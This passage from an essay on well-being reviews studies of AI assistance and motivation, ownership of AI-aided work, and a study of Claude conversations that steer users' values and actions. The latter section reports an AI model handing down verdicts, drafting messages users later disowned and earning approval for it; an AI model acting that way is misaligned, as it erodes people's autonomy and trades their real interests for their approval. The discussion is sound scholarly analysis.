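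Nick Bostrom takes the idea much further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a world in which technology has solved practically every problem, so people don't need to work. He points out that many leisure activities would lose their purpose too. People wouldn't need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, and Leah wouldn't need to study Italian if a machine could put the knowledge straight into her brain.

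Leah currently has plenty of worthwhile things to engage with, in the letters and in Italian literature, but she lacks the engagement. In Bostrom's world, people could adjust their own minds to be fascinated by anything they liked, but they might struggle to find something that deserved it. Hedonists needn't mind, since fascination is pleasant whatever its object. A hybrid theorist, however, has to ask which activities would still be worthwhile when nobody needs them done.

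Bostrom suggests that people could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole using only a club. Leah could resolve to learn Italian the slow way. On a hybrid theory, the benefit to her depends on whether the slow way includes something worthwhile that the machine would skip, such as gradually getting to know how her grandmother thought. If it is only a longer route to the same knowledge, her resolution seems more like Sisyphus's passion for rolling his stone, which isn't a worthwhile activity.

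Bostrom also thinks that some purposes could remain because other people's wishes and traditions can require our own effort. Suppose the last letter in the box asks Leah to learn the language herself, a little at a time, as her grandmother once learned English. No machine could do that for her. But if she did it only out of guilt, Raz would doubt that it did her much good.

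## What AI assistance does to people's motivation

Leah's assistant could teach her to notice her grandmother's jokes, or it could leave her with nothing to do but read the translation. Since 2025, several teams have tried to find out which is more typical of AI assistance by asking people how interesting or enjoyable a task was and whether the result felt like their own.

### Working alone after working with AI

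*AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025), an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, describes four experiments that Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and three co-authors published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. About 3,500 participants did everyday office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both without it.

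The team also wrote about the experiments for *Harvard Business Review*, in an article which the American Association for Physician Leadership republished as *Research*. They say that AI made the work better and quicker. But Braun reports that intrinsic motivation fell by 11 per cent and boredom rose by 20 per cent when people who had used AI then had to work without it. If people had rated their interest at 5 out of 7, a fall of 11 per cent would take it to about 4.5. Braun doesn't say how much the work improved, or whether the percentages compare the second task with the first or AI users with everyone else. The comparison matters because two writing tasks in a row might bore people a little even if they hadn't used AI.

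Wu's team thinks people lost interest because they didn't feel fully in charge of what they had produced with AI. That would explain why the first task felt less engaging, but it less naturally explains why people were bored by the second, where they were in charge of everything. Perhaps writing an email unaided seems tedious after watching ChatGPT write one in seconds. If so, the boredom may pass, much as people in Goswami and Urminsky's experiments soon went back to work after their pay stopped. One of the team's suggestions to employers is to alternate between AI-assisted and independent tasks, although this includes the switch from AI-assisted to independent work that people found boring.

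The result matters to any hybrid theory because it concerns a loss of engagement, but how much it matters depends on the activity. On the multiplicative rule, losing a little enjoyment of a Facebook post barely reduces a person's well-being, because the post has so little worth. The same loss would reduce a novelist's well-being far more if she used AI for her emails in the morning and then found her own chapter dull in the afternoon, but these experiments didn't include anyone like her.

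### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people did instead of asking how they felt. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

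The average share of the final problems that people skipped was:

| | Had used AI | Had not used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 8% | 1% |

The first result is hard to interpret because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people with AI could pass this test without knowing any arithmetic. The final sample included 185 of the 191 people with AI but only 120 of the 163 without it. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the smaller difference in skipping that they found could have been due to chance (p = 0.24). The reading experiment also began with a test, and the difference was clearer there.

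In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, compared with 5 per cent for people who had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had done about equally well at the start, but people had chosen how to use the AI. Someone who wants to finish quickly will ask for answers and skip problems, so getting answers may not have caused the skipping.

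Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability, which seems too strong. People who had got their answers from the AI had practised less, so the last few problems were probably harder for them, and they may have skipped some because they couldn't do them. Skipping is also weak evidence about enjoyment, since few people do fractions because they enjoy them. Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Instant answers may change how long people think a problem should take, or people who never struggle alone may not learn what they are capable of. The second would be a serious loss for someone learning the piano, because she might give up before reaching the part she would have enjoyed.

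### When AI makes a task more enjoyable

Both of these teams measured motivation after taking the AI away, but people may enjoy themselves more while they still have it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A random half of the sessions allowed AI, with ChatGPT open in a browser tab on each computer.

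Students without AI rated their enjoyment at 5.22 out of 10 on average, and access to AI raised this by 0.58. The increase was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.063). About 30 per cent of the students who could use AI didn't, so if access made no difference to them, the average gain for those who did was about 0.8. AI had almost no effect on how skilled or effective students felt. Contractor and Reyes compare their result with an earlier experiment by Noy and Zhang, in which ChatGPT raised knowledge workers' enjoyment of a task by 0.47 standard deviations.

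For Kagan and Adams, it matters what the students were enjoying. The students spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and many asked ChatGPT to explain things. A student who now understands how gene editing works may be enjoying the subject, while another may just be relieved that she doesn't have to write the essay. Contractor and Reyes classified 61 per cent of the AI users as working with the AI, 9 per cent as having it do the work, and 27 per cent as doing both. The 0.58 figure is an average that includes all these users and the students who never opened ChatGPT, so we can't tell how much of it is relief.

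Other research also finds that AI can increase interest. The literature review in *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites experiments in which students were more motivated by AI-assisted teaching than by conventional teaching. Its explanation, based on self-determination theory, is that a tutor that offers choices and adapts its help can make students feel more autonomous and capable. But a course with AI may also differ from a conventional one in other ways, including its novelty.

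These results are compatible with the boredom that Wu's team found, since a task can be more pleasant with AI and then seem duller without it. People who always have an assistant may rarely notice this dullness. It is more of a problem for activities whose value lies in doing them oneself.

The experiments share some weaknesses. Liu's participants were working for a small payment, and Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance would affect what they earned, so few of these people had chosen the activity because they cared about it. Contractor and Reyes tested students again a week later, but the enjoyment ratings come from the first session. Newer models have since overtaken both GPT-4o, which the students used, and GPT-5. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results, because a better model is more useful for learning but also makes it more tempting to let the model do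 the writing.

### Whose work it feels like

*Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026) describes a study in which 162 people, some of them musical experts, created music with AI tools that did a small, medium or large part of the work. When the tools did more, people found the task less demanding but felt less in control and less as though the music was theirs. The effect was stronger for the experts.

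*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reaches a similar conclusion about writing. People can be less satisfied when they take a passive role in the early creative stages, and better writers may suffer more from being left out. This makes sense, because experts have more to contribute and so lose more when a machine takes their place.

In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), students on introductory programming courses describe the same feeling. One said that AI "takes away that feeling of, 'oh, I did this on my own.'" Others thought the loss was slight, and one suggested that using AI only a little might preserve the sense of accomplishment. These are students' own accounts, so they are better evidence of what the experience is like than of how common or large the effect is.

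Some of this may be an accurate response to having done less, rather than a loss of engagement. If AI wrote most of a student's program, she is in much the same position as the radiologist who mostly approves a machine's readings, and a weaker sense of accomplishment is warranted. Warm congratulations from the assistant might restore the feeling and improve her answers on a questionnaire. On a joint-necessity view, this would do her little good, because she would still have little achievement to enjoy unless she wrote more of the program herself.

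However, people's feelings of ownership don't always reflect how much they contributed. A composer who chooses carefully among an AI's suggestions might underestimate how much her judgement shaped the result. The experiment by He measured whether people felt the music was their own, not how much they had contributed to it.

### Values and actions that aren't one's own

A person can also be fully engaged with something because an AI has told her to care about it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic.

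They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less consistent with them. They use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person across situations, not passing preferences. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job. If Claude gets him to give weight to titles and pay when he really cares about creative fulfilment, it distorts his value judgement. If it drafts a cover letter that leaves out his real motives and he sends it, it distorts his action.

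Researchers can't usually see a person's real values in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. They looked for people handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Someone who asks Claude to tell her whether she is a good person might count as a moderate case, and someone who says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance as a severe one. Anthropic gives roughly these rates:

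| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Of actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These averages include many conversations about software, where such problems are rare. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, including distorted beliefs. Typically, people asked whether they were in the wrong or what to say to a partner, and Claude gave a verdict or wrote the message for them.

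Another Claude model did the rating, on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this counts it as agreement when one rater chose "mild" and the other "moderate", so the rates are best read as rough estimates.

Evidence of actual distortion was rarer. Sharma and colleagues found distorted actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. In one group of cases, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say the words weren't really theirs. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample, but they point out that people may not notice such a change, or may not return to tell Claude.

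Hybrid theories treat these cases differently. Suppose a woman asks Claude about a quarrel with her boyfriend, and it convinces her that independence matters more than compromise. She leaves him and becomes fully engaged in a life on her own. On a joint-necessity view that requires only engagement and worth, her new life benefits her if it is worthwhile. A theorist who adds an autonomy condition like Sumner's would object that the values she now lives by aren't her own.

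Sharma and colleagues' definition also differs from a hybrid theory because it ignores whether what a person values is worthwhile. They think values are something "each person must discover for themselves". By their definition, if Claude persuaded a man who really cared about titles and pay to put creative fulfilment first, that would distort his values just as much as persuading someone who cared about creative fulfilment to put titles and pay first. A hybrid theorist might think Claude had done the man some good. Their definition also implies that if the grass counter asked Claude to help plan her route across the lawn, the conversation would leave her fully empowered.

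### What users thought of these conversations

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. The people who choose to rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. But if people disliked having Claude judge or decide for them, we would expect lower ratings.

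People gave their conversations below-average ratings when there were signs that their value judgements or actions had actually been out of line with their values. The researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs, so low ratings are to be expected and don't show that people come to regret handing over their decisions. People who had adopted false beliefs, often without realising it, still rated their conversations highly.

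A thumbs up is poor evidence of the endorsement that Dworkin or Anthropic has in mind, because a person can be pleased with an AI-written message when she sends it and wish a week later that she had written it herself. Training models simply to win approval would be worrying. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind that developers use to score replies during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

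Mona's agent changed her without her knowledge, but most of these people asked for what they got. Asking for a verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else can be harmless. Rosa also got her reasons for studying chemistry from her father, and she took months to make them her own. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether someone who took a value from Claude later thought it over and made it her own, or dropped it the next day.
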